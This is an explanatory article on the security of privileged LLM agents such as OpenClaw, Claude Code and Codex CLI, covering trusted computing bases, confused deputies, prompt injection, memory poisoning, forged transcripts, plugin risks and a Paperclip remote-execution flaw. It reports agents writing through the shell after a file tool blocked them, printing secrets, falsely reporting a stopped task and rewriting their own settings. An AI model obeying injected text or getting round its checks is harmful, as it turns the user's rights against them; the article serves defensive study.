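# Security of LLM agents with broad system privileges and the minimal trusted computing base

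## Agents, system privileges and the trusted computing base

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses and runs tools in a loop to reach a goal. Besides producing text, as a chatbot does, an agent writes files, runs commands, sends messages and installs software. On a personal computer, it usually does so with all the rights of the person who started it. Security engineers want to know how someone else could gain control of those rights, and which parts of the system must work correctly to prevent it. They call those parts the trusted computing base, a term the US Department of Defense made standard in the 1980s.

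### The parts of an agent

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) follows the request "Document the weather forecast for next week in a spreadsheet" through an agent. The request arrives as a chat message. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, checks that the sender may talk to the agent and then builds the model's input. That input contains standing instructions, the conversation so far, stored notes such as the user's location, and descriptions of the available tools and skills. The model may run on the same machine or on a provider's servers.

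The model returns text, and when that text has the form of a tool call, the harness parses it and carries it out. A tool is an operation that the model can request from the harness, such as writing a file, searching the web or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). For the forecast, the model first outputs a call to a weather service. The harness makes the call, appends the answer to the list of messages and sends the updated list back to the model. The model then outputs a call to write the figures into a spreadsheet. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or when the harness reaches its maximum number of rounds. The model never accesses the disk or the network directly, because the harness carries out its tool calls.

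Users can extend an agent with skills, plugins and tool servers. A skill is an installable package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells the model how to do a task. The model picks the tool calls at run time, so the same skill can lead to different actions in a different conversation or under a different model. Pirch and colleagues therefore warn against the common assumption that a skill is a fixed sequence of steps. A plugin is third-party code that the harness loads, usually with all the rights of the harness process. (Pirch and colleagues use "plugin" more broadly, for both skills and tools.) A tool server is a separate program that offers tools to the agent, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software.

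Agents also keep state between tasks. The ones that Pirch and colleagues studied store their name, manner and long-term memory in plain text files, alongside credentials and permissions. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, the harness periodically summarizes old material, and an error or planted sentence that survives in the summary can influence later tasks. The same files usually contain security rules for the model, but no code enforces them. The rules are part of the model's input text, and later text can override them.

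### What a user's rights reach

An operating system records which user each process, or running program, belongs to. When a process tries to open a file, the system checks the file's permissions against that user's identity. On an ordinary desktop machine, the program's purpose mostly doesn't affect the decision. Any command the process starts inherits the same identity. A harness that a developer launches from a terminal can therefore open any file the developer can, unless something else restricts it.

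On a developer's machine, a process running under the user's account can usually access the source code of every project, the private keys that log in to servers, access tokens for cloud accounts and code repositories, and the browser's saved sessions. It can usually also change the scripts that run each time the developer opens a terminal, and those changes remain after the task ends. It can normally contact any address on the internet. Without administrator rights, it cannot alter the operating system or read other people's private files, but these limits offer little protection on a laptop with one user, since nearly everything of value is in that user's account.

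Pirch and colleagues found that many current agents handle model output, run tools, use memory and access files at the same level of trust, with no boundaries between these functions.

### OpenClaw and the coding agents

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published in November 2025. In *The lobster sheds its shell for the third time*, Padmanabhan (2026) reports that Steinberger describes it as a weekend project first called "WhatsApp Relay". It became Clawd, then Moltbot after Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, objected to the name, and finally OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. It runs on a laptop, a home server or a rented server, and its user talks to it through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It can also start work on a schedule, without a new message.

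To act for its user, the agent needs keys for the model, credentials for the user's accounts and access to local files. According to Pirch and colleagues, its distinguishing feature is that it can extend itself by installing skills from a marketplace or changing its own code. By May 2026, the marketplaces offered more than a million skills.

OpenClaw spread quickly. Users of GitHub, the main site for sharing code, mark projects with stars, and OpenClaw had more than 100,000 by the end of January. Willison (2026) counted 196,000 in mid-February, less than three months after the first commit, and Pirch and colleagues reported more than 360,000 in May. In *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, an article on GitHub's blog, Cochran (2026) calls OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in the site's history.

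Stars are a poor measure of use, though. *OpenClaw dépasse React sur GitHub avec 250 000 étoiles en 4 mois*, an article on a French developers' site, notes that people can buy stars or have agents generate them, and it reports a disputed claim that OpenClaw starred its own repository on installation. The contributor count is probably better evidence of a real following. OpenClaw credited 933 people with work on version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026. Neither number measures how many copies are running. Other developers have built variants with tighter security, less code or an outer sandbox.

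Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI have a narrower job. A developer typically starts one in a terminal, inside a project's directory, and gives it programming work. Pirch and colleagues exclude coding agents from their study, which they consider more tightly controlled in their execution environment, tools and privilege boundaries. The difference is one of degree, since Claude Code and Codex CLI can also run shell commands on the developer's machine. Where no sandbox or approval step restricts them, those commands can do anything the developer's account can.

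### Rights used for someone else

Prompt injection is text from an outsider that the model treats as an instruction. The outsider does not need to contact the agent directly. In the forecast task, the page with the weather data could also contain a sentence addressed to the model. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on OpenClaw with a web page whose embedded instruction replaced the user's request and made the agent output a string the attacker had chosen. That test changed only what the agent wrote. What else an injected instruction can do depends on the agent's rights.

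Computer scientists described the underlying problem long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. Customers ran a shared compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost its billing information.

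The compiler contained no malicious code, unlike a Trojan horse, which is a useful-looking program that secretly exploits the rights of whoever runs it. According to Hardy, the problem arose because the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not indicate which of them a given write relied on. Such a program becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate rights induces it to use them on their behalf. An agent that acts on a sentence in a web page is in much the same position, because it holds the user's rights and the model receives the user's words and the page's words in one input.

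The company first added a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each grant a specific right to whoever holds them. With capabilities, the customer would have passed the compiler a token for the output file instead of a name, and could not have passed one for the bills because the customer didn't have one.

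*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives a more general rule, least privilege, under which every program and every user works with only the rights the job requires. An error then does less damage, and if someone misuses a right, investigators have fewer programs to examine. Pirch and colleagues suggest applying the rule to agents, which would deny a weather skill access to private email and a spreadsheet skill an unrestricted shell. The rule is harder to apply to a general assistant because its job is not fixed when it starts. The same process may handle a forecast in the morning and a tax return in the afternoon, and it is tempting to grant it the rights for both from the start.

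Engineers can restrict a program in several ways. A sandbox enforces limits on the files, processes and network that a program can reach. Egress control restricts only which network destinations a process may contact. Information-flow control labels data by origin and secrecy and checks the labels before the data reaches a destination. Saltzer and Schroeder mention an early, partial example, the ADEPT system, which gave each output file the highest classification found among its inputs.

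### The trusted computing base

Sandboxes and label checks are software too, and they can fail. The trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of all components whose failure could break a stated security property. The historical source for the term is the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, which graded computer systems for work with classified information. Its glossary defines the TCB as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. Here, a policy is the set of written rules that a monitor or sandbox enforces. The Orange Book also requires designers to build the TCB so that protection does not depend on anything outside it.

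Which components belong to the TCB depends on the security property. For example, preventing a developer from reading a colleague's private files on a shared machine depends on the hardware, the kernel (the privileged core of the operating system) and the programs that run with administrator rights. An agent in the developer's account is outside the TCB for this property, because the colleague's files stay private however the agent fails.

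Now suppose the property is that the developer's server key never leaves the machine without consent. Any process in the developer's account can read the key and open a network connection, so the TCB includes the harness, every plugin and every program the agent starts. It also includes the model if the harness carries out any tool call the model outputs. If a sandbox hides the key from the agent and everything the agent starts, the sandbox and its settings replace all of these in the TCB.

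"Trusted" here means relied upon, not trustworthy. If a developer installs a stranger's plugin without reading its code, and the plugin runs inside the harness, the safety of the key depends on that plugin. It is therefore a trusted component, even if the developer distrusts its author.

Researchers studying OpenClaw apply the term differently. Deng and colleagues describe the agent's core, a component named pi-coding-agent, as a minimal TCB, with third-party plugins outside it. That may describe how the developers divided the code, but a plugin with access to the host can break most of the properties that a user cares about, and Deng and colleagues call the trust boundary "partially ambiguous". In their threat model, they also trust the hardware, the host operating system and the model's weights (the numbers that training produced). Pirch and colleagues treat the model as completely untrusted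 and want protections to hold whatever it outputs. The two positions are closer than they sound, because weights that nobody has tampered with can still yield a harmful tool call after a hostile page enters the input, and Deng and colleagues count that among the threats. They sort threats and defences by the stages of an agent's operation, and "lifecycle layers" refers to separate defences at initialization, input, memory, decision and execution.

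### Anderson's reference monitor

The standard for the mechanism that decides on each access predates the Orange Book. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer. The threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run any program. The study proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a subject (a user or program) to use an object (a file, a device or another program) against a list of what that subject may do.

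Such a mechanism has to meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter the monitor can switch off the protection. It must always be invoked; any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standard. And it must be verifiable, which for Anderson meant small enough for people to analyse and test it and to be sure that the tests are complete, because otherwise nobody can know that the checks work in every case.

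Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial system of the time, the Honeywell 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even while acting for a user, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself did not meet the requirements for a monitor either. With its supporting software, it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and it was not tamper-proof, since testers had broken into it several times.

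The Orange Book repeated the three requirements but used "trusted computing base" more broadly, to include protection mechanisms too large or complex to meet the last one. Any system that enforces a policy has a TCB, but far fewer systems have a reference monitor in Anderson's full sense.

Anderson stated the concept's assumptions explicitly, and one is that the system positively identifies every user at all times. That identification is less informative when an agent acts for the user. When a harness opens a file, the operating system correctly identifies the process as the user's, but it has no record of whether the request came from the user's message or from a downloaded page.

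## How outside text and requests become actions with the user's rights

Outside text can reach the model during a task, or it can be stored in the agent's files and take effect in a later task. An outsider can also bypass the model by sending requests directly to the interface people use to configure and start agents. All three routes can lead to a process that runs with the rights of the account the agent runs under.

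### One run, from a message to a system call

In the earlier weather forecast task from Pirch and colleagues, the model could fill in the spreadsheet by running a short script through the shell tool. The script would open the file with a system call, which is a program's request to the kernel. The table shows the run up to that call and on to the notes that the agent keeps.

| Step | What enters the model's input | Where a check could stand |
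|---|---|---|
| A message, a web request or a timer starts the run | The message and anything quoted in it | At the gateway, before the run starts |
| The harness builds the input | Saved notes, earlier conversation, descriptions of tools and skills | At the loading of each file or description |
| The model requests the forecast | Nothing new | In the harness, between the parsed call and the tool |
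| The weather service answers | The answer, or the text of an error | Before the harness adds the answer to the input |
| The model requests a shell command that runs the script | Nothing new | In the harness again, on the text of the command |
| The script opens the spreadsheet for writing | Nothing new | In the kernel, through file permissions and any sandbox |
| The harness saves notes about the task | Nothing yet, but the notes enter later runs | Before the harness writes the notes |

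The gateway is the part of the harness that receives messages. It can require senders to pair with the agent first, or accept messages only from accounts on a list. These checks control who can message the agent, but a permitted sender can still forward a stranger's email, and the model will receive the stranger's text.

The user has even less control over tool results. Someone else runs the weather service and decides what its answers and error messages contain. An operating system reports a failed operation as a number from a fixed list, but a failed tool call returns ordinary text. Li, Huang and colleagues point out in *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) that whoever controls that text can influence what the agent does next.

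Pirch and colleagues identify three boundaries between the network and the disk. The gateway guards the first. The second separates the core of the harness from what the model can reach directly, such as the session logs and the tools. The third separates the harness from the host's file system.

A check near the start of this path can use the origin of a piece of text, but it can only predict what the text will lead to. The kernel handles the exact operation but has no record of the text's origin, so it can only enforce limits that apply regardless of why the operation was requested, such as a ban on writing outside the project's directory. The harness, which is between these two points, receives each tool call and could, in principle, record what the model had read beforehand. For a shell command, though, it receives only the command's text, which reveals little about what happens if the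 command runs a script.

### Why every input has the same authority

Because the model receives everything in one input, it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. The harness carries out the model's tool calls with the same rights whichever part of the text prompted them. Li and colleagues compare this to running everything at ring 0. Rings are processor privilege levels; the kernel runs at ring 0 and ordinary programs usually run at ring 3. The comparison is figurative, since the harness is an ordinary program and the kernel still confines it to the user's account. But the agent has no lower privilege level to which the harness could assign the text of a web page.

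*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a formal definition of the confused deputy that makes it easy to compare an agent with Hardy's compiler. Let U be the party that makes a request, D the deputy, and (o, r) the right r over an object o. D is a confused deputy if

(o, r) ∉ Priv(U), (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), and D exercises (o, r) as a consequence of U's request.

In Hardy's story, U was the customer and o was the billing file. In the forecast task, U could be whoever wrote the page with the weather data, and o could be the user's private server key. That person has no right to read the key, but the agent does. If the agent reads the key because of a sentence on the page, that sentence is the request, and all the conditions hold.

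*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term "confused deputy" more narrowly, only for cases in which the authenticated user lacks a right that the agent has. Its example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it also does administrative work. Under this definition, an agent that runs on a laptop with exactly the owner's rights can never be a confused deputy, whatever it reads on the web.

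The choice of definition matters because the two cases need different remedies. To stop the salary request, the harness can compare the employee's rights with the agent's and use the smaller set. The same comparison would not stop the web page attack, because the laptop's owner is allowed to read the key. To stop that attack, the harness would have to identify whose text led to the call.

According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), agents also differ from the older case in how the confusion arises. Hardy's customer named a file in an explicit call, and the compiler could be expected to treat the same call the same way every time. An agent's decision is probabilistic and depends on the rest of its input, so a passed test is weaker evidence of how it will behave later. The request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's output, and authority passes from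 a person to an agent, then to its sub-agents and on to outside services.

The paper gives an example in which a user lets an agent read an inbox to summarize invoices. One email contains a request for payment, which the agent passes to a finance agent without the read-only restriction. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts the instruction. The service correctly identifies the caller but has no information showing that the request came from an email or that the user had allowed only a summary.

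### Operating-system protections inside the agent

Operating systems have kept mutually distrustful programs apart for decades, so Li and colleagues asked how many operating-system mechanisms exist inside an agent. They drew up their list from operating-system textbooks because a list built from known attacks on agents would have left out any mechanism whose absence nobody had yet exploited. The list has 116 mechanisms in 19 subsystems, such as files, scheduling, networking and identity. They treated the model as the processor and looked only at what surrounds it. For each mechanism, they searched product documentation, source code where it was open, and the research literature from 2022 to 2026.

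| Verdict | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | The agent has an equivalent, and existing defences carry over | 11 |
| Degraded | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's compliance or on a check that another path avoids | 26 |
| Missing | Li and colleagues found no counterpart | 65 |
| Mutated | A counterpart exists but behaves differently, so the usual reasoning fails | 14 |

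Nine of the 116 are also labeled "novel", for problems without a precedent in operating systems. For example, a runaway task uses up both computing time and money, because providers bill for a model's work by the token, a unit of text.

Seven of the 11 equivalents are plain functions such as reading a file. The other four are protections at the boundary between the agent and the host: sandboxes, virtual machines, separate memory for each process, and hooks, which let outside code inspect a tool call before it runs. The missing mechanisms are mostly protections between the parts of the agent itself, including privilege levels, quotas, transactions that can undo a half-finished task, and a log that the logged program cannot alter. Nine of the 12 file mechanisms are missing, as are all six for limiting and accounting for resources.

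The map gives a debugger the same weight as a privilege boundary, so the number 65 doesn't measure danger. Some of the missing protections also exist in the layer below the agent. For example, a container can cap the whole agent's memory even though the agent sets no limit for each task. That cap protects the host, but it doesn't protect the agent's tasks from one another or affect whether text from a web page can trigger a payment.

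Li and colleagues reached 84 of the 116 verdicts by argument, based on their own analysis of documentation and design. Ten verdicts rest on published attacks, measurements or documentation, and 25 on new experiments, with three mechanisms counted in both groups. "Missing" therefore means that a search found nothing, and a single counterexample in a product's code could overturn a verdict.

### Tests on three command-line agents

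Documentation often doesn't make clear whether a boundary is enforced in code or is only an instruction in the model's prompt. To determine this for 25 mechanisms, Li and colleagues ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's similar agent, Gemini CLI. Every run started in a fresh container without internet access.

In some runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which shows what the harness blocks regardless of the model's behavior. In others, the model gpt-6.1-sol chose the actions, usually with five repetitions per test. Li and colleagues judged the outcome from the container's files and processes because tool output is not always accurate. One tool had printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused.

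They also varied the permission mode. In the default and "edits" modes, Claude Code asks the user for approval and Codex CLI runs inside a kernel-enforced sandbox. The "bypass" mode removes both protections.

In the file access test, the agent had to write a harmless marker file outside its workspace. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked this even in bypass mode, including when the path went through a symbolic link (a file that points to another location). The shell tool had no such check. With the real model in control, Gemini CLI wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. Nobody was attacking the agent, and the model used the shell only to finish its task.

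Li and colleagues conclude that these agents enforce boundaries per tool rather than per process. This is accurate for bypass mode, where a shell command reached the forbidden path under all three agents. It is too broad for the other modes, where Codex CLI's sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt both held. Unlike a check inside the file tool, a kernel sandbox covers every process the agent starts.

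**Network access.** Claude Code and Gemini CLI have built-in tools for fetching web pages, which check the destination before connecting. But a shell command reached a host on the internal network under both agents and under Codex CLI, which has no fetch tool. When the real model had to fetch a page from that host, it succeeded in all five runs under Codex CLI and one of five under Gemini CLI, and it never tried under Claude Code. The model was the same each time, so the difference probably comes from each product's standing instructions and tools. Users cannot rely on Claude Code's result as protection, because its harness would not have stopped the shell command.

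**Configuration.** In the experiment, all three agents could overwrite their own settings files in bypass mode, and Gemini CLI could also do so in edits mode. Settings load at the start of each session, so a change may outlast the task that caused it. The experiment did not test whether the agents would then adopt the altered settings.

An agent can start sub-agents to work on parts of a task. In all 45 runs of this test, a sub-agent could write outside the workspace if and only if its parent could. Claude Code's documentation describes separate permissions for sub-agents, so the runs probably show what happens when nobody sets any. Least privilege would call for sub-agents not to inherit their parent's rights by default, since a sub-agent that only has to read web pages doesn't need to write files.

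A sub-agent's report also counts as outside text if the sub-agent has been reading web pages. The harness labels each report with its sender. Claude Code and Gemini CLI format reports so that a false label inside one cannot pass for the real label, but in Codex CLI a false label looks the same as the real one. Li and colleagues checked only the label and did not measure whether a false one changes the parent agent's behaviour.

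A process can often read the environment variables of the same user's other processes. These variables are settings a program receives when it starts, and they may include keys to paid services. Such reads were possible under all three harnesses. When asked to read such a secret, the real model printed it in all five runs under Codex CLI and in four of five under Claude Code, but masked it every time under Gemini CLI.

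Stopping a task was also unreliable. Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task while the process kept running, and Gemini CLI had no tool to stop one. Codex CLI stopped the right process. A user who notices a problem and tries to stop the task may therefore believe it has ended when it is still running.

Sixteen of the 25 tested verdicts matched the earlier analysis and seven needed more precise wording. The remaining two moved from "missing" to "degraded" because the agents did have task handles and sender labels, though weak ones. Li and colleagues estimate that at least half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing if the untested verdicts changed at the same rate. That rate, two in 25 or 8%, would move about seven of the 84 analytic verdicts and leave 58 mechanisms missing, which is half of the 116. But they chose the 25 mechanisms because they could test them safely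 in a container and the documentation left doubts, so the rate may not apply to the rest.

The experiments also covered only specific versions of three products (Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0), one model, and runs without a person at the keyboard. In everyday use, a user may notice an odd command and refuse it. Five successes in five runs are weak evidence that the behaviour is constant, since the true rate could be as low as 57% at the 95% confidence level. The experiments tested whether a boundary holds, not how often an attack succeeds.

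### Stored text as a delayed route

OpenClaw reloads its files of instructions and memory each time it starts. *ZoneClaw* (2026) puts this in one line. If W is the content of those files and u the user's instruction, the model's input at the start of a session is

C₀ = W ∥ u,

where ∥ means that one text follows the other. Both the user and the agent can change W, so a sentence that enters it once comes back at the start of every later session, ahead of anything the user types. Security researchers call it memory poisoning when an outsider gets such a sentence in. An ordinary prompt injection works only while the hostile page is in the model's input. After memory poisoning, the page can disappear.

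In a case study by Deng and colleagues, an invented rule in OpenClaw's memory made the agent refuse a harmless request in a later session. The user would notice only that the agent had become unusually strict.

Li and colleagues found that in all three command-line agents, text the agent wrote to a memory file reappeared in the model's input at the next session, and a note in the user-level file appeared in every project. Deleting the file did not remove the text, because a copy remained in the session's transcript.

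*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways outside text can get into an agent's memory. The agent may follow an instruction in the text to store something. It may follow a standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant, which leaves the choice to the model. It may condense a long conversation into a summary. Or it may turn a completed task into a skill for future use. The outside text has to contain something that looks like a command only in the first case.

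This is why filters against prompt injection don't solve the problem. A filter that looks for instructions will miss a false statement of fact that seems worth remembering. Dash and colleagues list nine weaknesses behind such attacks, and several have nothing to do with the model. There is typically no check between the decision to save something and the write to disk. The store keeps no reliable record of where an entry came from, so the harness later loads it as the agent's own knowledge. Skills are a more serious risk than facts because they are stored procedures that directly control what the agent does. Some agents also revise their skills after each use and treat a run without errors as proof that every step belongs in the skill.

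Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful if the attacker's instruction, or a paraphrase of it, ends up in the agent's memory. In their tests on OpenClaw and on Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, about half of the attacks succeeded on average. Agents that wrote to memory and consulted it more readily were easier to attack, which is a problem because users want agents that remember things.

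In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) tested both whether OpenClaw and Claude Code stored malicious text and whether the stored text later caused harm. The attacker could only publish material. A user then gave that material to the agent and asked a question about it that was unrelated to the attack. In a new session, the user asked for routine office work, such as a calendar entry, in a simulated workspace. The attack succeeded if the agent disclosed private information while doing this work.

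| | OpenClaw | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Planted rule reached memory | 73.7% | 66.9% |
| Stored rule caused a leak in a later session | 55.5% | 81.7% |

The second rate for Claude Code is higher than the first, so the later sessions must have started with the rule already in memory. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough figure for the whole route, about 40% for OpenClaw and 55% for Claude Code. These are averages, and the rate of later leaks ranged from 31% to 93% depending on the agent and the model. Under OpenClaw, the rule reached memory 99% of the time from plain text but only 55% from an image, perhaps because the agent has to open an image with a tool and is then more likely to treat its content as foreign.

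The agents still answered the user's original question correctly in more than 80% of cases, so the user had little reason to suspect anything. Huang and colleagues also tried a defence in the prompt, which often kept the rule out of memory but did little once the rule was stored.

All of these figures come from three models, two by DeepSeek and one from the Qwen family. Claude Code normally runs Anthropic's models, which Huang and colleagues did not test, so the rates may be a poor guide to a typical installation. The harness does not check before the write, whichever model a user picks.

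A saved session is another form of stored text. When a user resumes an interrupted session, the harness loads the old messages from its transcript back into the model's input. Li and colleagues added a forged record to such transcripts, and all three agents loaded it as a message from the user, in 24 of 24 runs. The agents ignored forged records in the wrong format, so the harness does check a record's format, but it cannot check who wrote it. A forged message is harder to defend against than a hostile web page, because even a model that has learned to distrust outside text will treat the message as the user's own words.

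Li and colleagues accept that someone who can edit a transcript can already write to the user's files and could do plenty of harm without the agent, and they do not call the behaviour an exploit. It becomes a problem when the agent itself does the editing. Claude Code and Codex CLI could both rewrite their own transcripts in bypass mode, so an injected instruction in one session could supply the "user messages" of the next. This ability also makes the transcript poor evidence after an incident. Resuming a session did not restore the earlier permission mode, which limits the damage somewhat, although in Claude Code a scheduled task survived.

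In a few experiments, the model made up for a missing check. A false date in a note changed no decision in 30 runs because the model read the time from the system clock, but when a tool returned a false time, the model accepted it in all 15 runs. Only Claude Code's file-writing tool refuses to overwrite a file that has changed since the agent last read it, yet the real model never destroyed the newer version in 99 valid runs. It usually read the file again first, which a different model might not do.

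### The control interface

An outsider can direct an agent without manipulating the model if the harness accepts commands directly. Many agent systems have a control interface, either a web page or an API, through which people create, configure and start agents. Anyone who can use it has power over the agents and, in some systems, over the machine.

Paperclip is an open-source program for running groups of agents, which it organizes into "companies". Its developers advertise it for businesses with no human staff. *Breaking the Paperclip* (Layani, August 2026) describes three flaws that the security company Oasis Security found in it. Paperclip connects agents to their surroundings through adapters. One adapter, by design, runs whatever command the agent's configuration names, so the configuration works like a program. Anyone who can add an agent with that adapter and start it can therefore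 run any program with the rights of the Paperclip server.

On servers with user accounts, Paperclip let anyone register without verifying their email address. A new user could then request a permanent API credential and approve their own request, because the approval step did not require a second person.

Creating a company required administrator rights, but importing one from a file required only the self-approved credential. The result was the same, and the file could define agents and the commands they would run. Together, the two gaps let a stranger with no account or stolen password run commands on the server. The flaw scored 10.0, the highest severity rating on the scale the industry uses. Paperclip's developers fixed it by applying one shared check to imports, so importing a new company now also requires administrator rights, but they left registration open.

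This is the same mistake as in Gemini CLI's file tool. The program offers two ways to get the same effect and checks only one of them. Anderson's rule that a monitor must always be invoked applies to both cases, and a better model would not have helped in either. Layani attributes the gap in Paperclip to its developers treating an import as moving data, when it installed something that could run.

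A related but less serious weakness affected several other addresses on the server. Paperclip let unidentified requests through and relied on each address to reject them, but some lacked that check. This exposed task data, instructions for agents and details of the installation, although an outsider also needed to know a valid identifier to get the task data. It is safer to refuse unidentified requests by default and list the few addresses that should be public.

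**Trust in local connections.** On a developer's own machine, Paperclip ran without accounts. It accepted connections only from the same machine and treated each as coming from an administrator, on the assumption that only the developer's own software could connect. But a web browser also runs on that machine, and it runs code from any page the developer opens. In a known technique called DNS rebinding, an attacker makes a website's name point to the visitor's own machine. The browser then sends the page's requests there while still treating them as requests to the original site. Paperclip did not check which name a request was addressed to, so a hostile page could send it commands as administrator once the developer opened the page. Paperclip now rejects requests addressed to an unfamiliar name.

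Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media that the authorization checks were the only thing between an outsider and full command execution on the server. The trusted computing base included every address that could create or start an agent, along with the code for registration, approval and import. None of these looks like a security mechanism for agents, so a developer could leave them out and count only the model, the tools and the sandbox.

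The flaws predate the August report. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41679* (2026) dates the advisory on the most severe flaw to 10 April, and version 2026.416.0 fixed that flaw. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-41679* (2026), includes a 23 April assessment that mentions a working demonstration but no attacks in practice.

Another entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Paperclipai package* (2026) describes an agent that sent a real email from a user's Gmail account without an attacker being involved. The user had connected the account to ChatGPT, but never to Paperclip or separately to Codex. The agent, which Paperclip ran through Codex, inherited the ChatGPT connection.

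## Plugins, skills and tool servers

An extension is outside material that the user chose to install, so it can enter the system without getting past the gateway or the agent opening a hostile page. The harm it can do without the model's involvement depends on its type.

| | Skill | Plugin | Tool server |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user installs | A folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts | Code for the harness to load | A separate program, or only the address of one that someone else runs |
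| Where it runs | The instructions enter the model's input; the scripts run as processes that the agent starts | Inside the harness process | In its own process on the user's machine, or on someone else's machine |
| Whose rights it has | The agent's, which are usually the user's | The harness's, which are usually the user's | The user's if it runs locally without a sandbox; otherwise its host's, plus any credentials the user gives it |
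| Does harm need the model's cooperation? | Usually, since the model must follow the instructions or start the script | No | Not for a local server; a remote one needs the agent to send it data or act on its answers |

A skill that contains an instruction to upload a private file does nothing until a model follows it, and a different model might refuse. A plugin's code, however, can run as soon as the harness loads it. A remote tool server cannot open the user's files, but it receives whatever the agent sends.

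Some products use "plugin" to mean a bundle, which complicates the comparison. JFrog, which sells storage for such packages, describes plugins for Claude Code and the code editor Cursor that combine skills, tool servers and hooks in *Stop Treating Coding Agent Plugins Like Settings*. A hook runs shell commands on the developer's machine when a particular event occurs in the agent, without the model having to call it. A user who installs a bundle for its written instructions may therefore also install code that runs automatically.

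### Why a plugin belongs to the trusted computing base

Because a plugin runs inside the harness process, it can read the harness's memory, including any keys there. It can also replace the functions that prompt the user for approval, so a monitor in the same process is not tamper-proof in Anderson's sense.

This is true whatever the plugin's author intended. Suppose an honest developer writes a calendar plugin with a serious bug in the code that reads invitations. An attacker could then gain the harness's rights by sending an invitation that exploits the bug, without the model making any mistake.

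OpenClaw's security policy states that "Plugins/extensions are part of OpenClaw's trusted computing base for a gateway", and gives them the same trust as local code on that machine. It describes the built-in functions that plugins use to run commands as conveniences that provide no sandbox. GitLab's advisory of 3 March 2026, *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary*, repeats that plugins run in-process as trusted code. The developers' description thus contradicts Deng and colleagues, who placed third-party plugins outside the TCB.

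Under this policy, a plugin that reads files or environment variables is behaving as expected. Anyone reporting a vulnerability has to show that something crossed a real boundary, for example by getting the gateway to load a plugin without authentication. The policy is consistent, because no boundary separates the plugin from the harness, but a user's main protection is then the decision whether to install the plugin.

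OpenClaw also offers plugin authors a shared library, fs-safe, that blocks writes outside a plugin's own workspace. The library catches mistakes in file-handling code, but OpenClaw says it is not a sandbox, and a plugin that can run shell commands can bypass it. In one benchmark of agent designs, malicious plugins always succeeded. To remove a plugin from the TCB, the harness has to run it with fewer rights, for example in a restricted process or in WebAssembly, a format in which code can call only the functions its host provides.

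### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

A vulnerable skill has a weakness that could lead to harm, perhaps through carelessness, whereas a malicious skill is designed to cause harm. Marketplace audits give very different numbers depending on which kind they count.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, looked for weaknesses of any kind. In December 2025, about two months after skills appeared in Claude Code, they collected 42,447 skills from the marketplaces skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They removed duplicates, near-empty files, non-English skills and skills whose source had disappeared, which left 31,132. A scanner with broad text patterns and a set of ready-made classifiers picked out 12,847 candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each candidate and confirmed or rejected the finding.

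This procedure flagged 8,126 skills, or 26.1%. On 200 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand, 86.7% of its flags were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that the true rate of vulnerable skills is between 23% and 30%.

About half of the flagged skills, 12.8% of the total, had only minor weaknesses such as a dependency without a fixed version. Another 8.1% did something ambiguous, such as sending data to an outside address, and 5.2% had severe patterns such as deliberately unreadable code or the collection of credentials. Liu, Wang and colleagues say the severe patterns strongly suggest malice, but their manual review provides only limited support for this. They found clear signs of malicious intent in 23 of the 87 skills with the highest risk. Security tools are especially easy to misclassify, because a legitimate program for testing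 defences also has to read credentials.

The rate was 40.6% for skills with scripts and 24.2% for those with instructions alone. Recent maintenance made no measurable difference, so a recent update is a poor reason to trust a skill.

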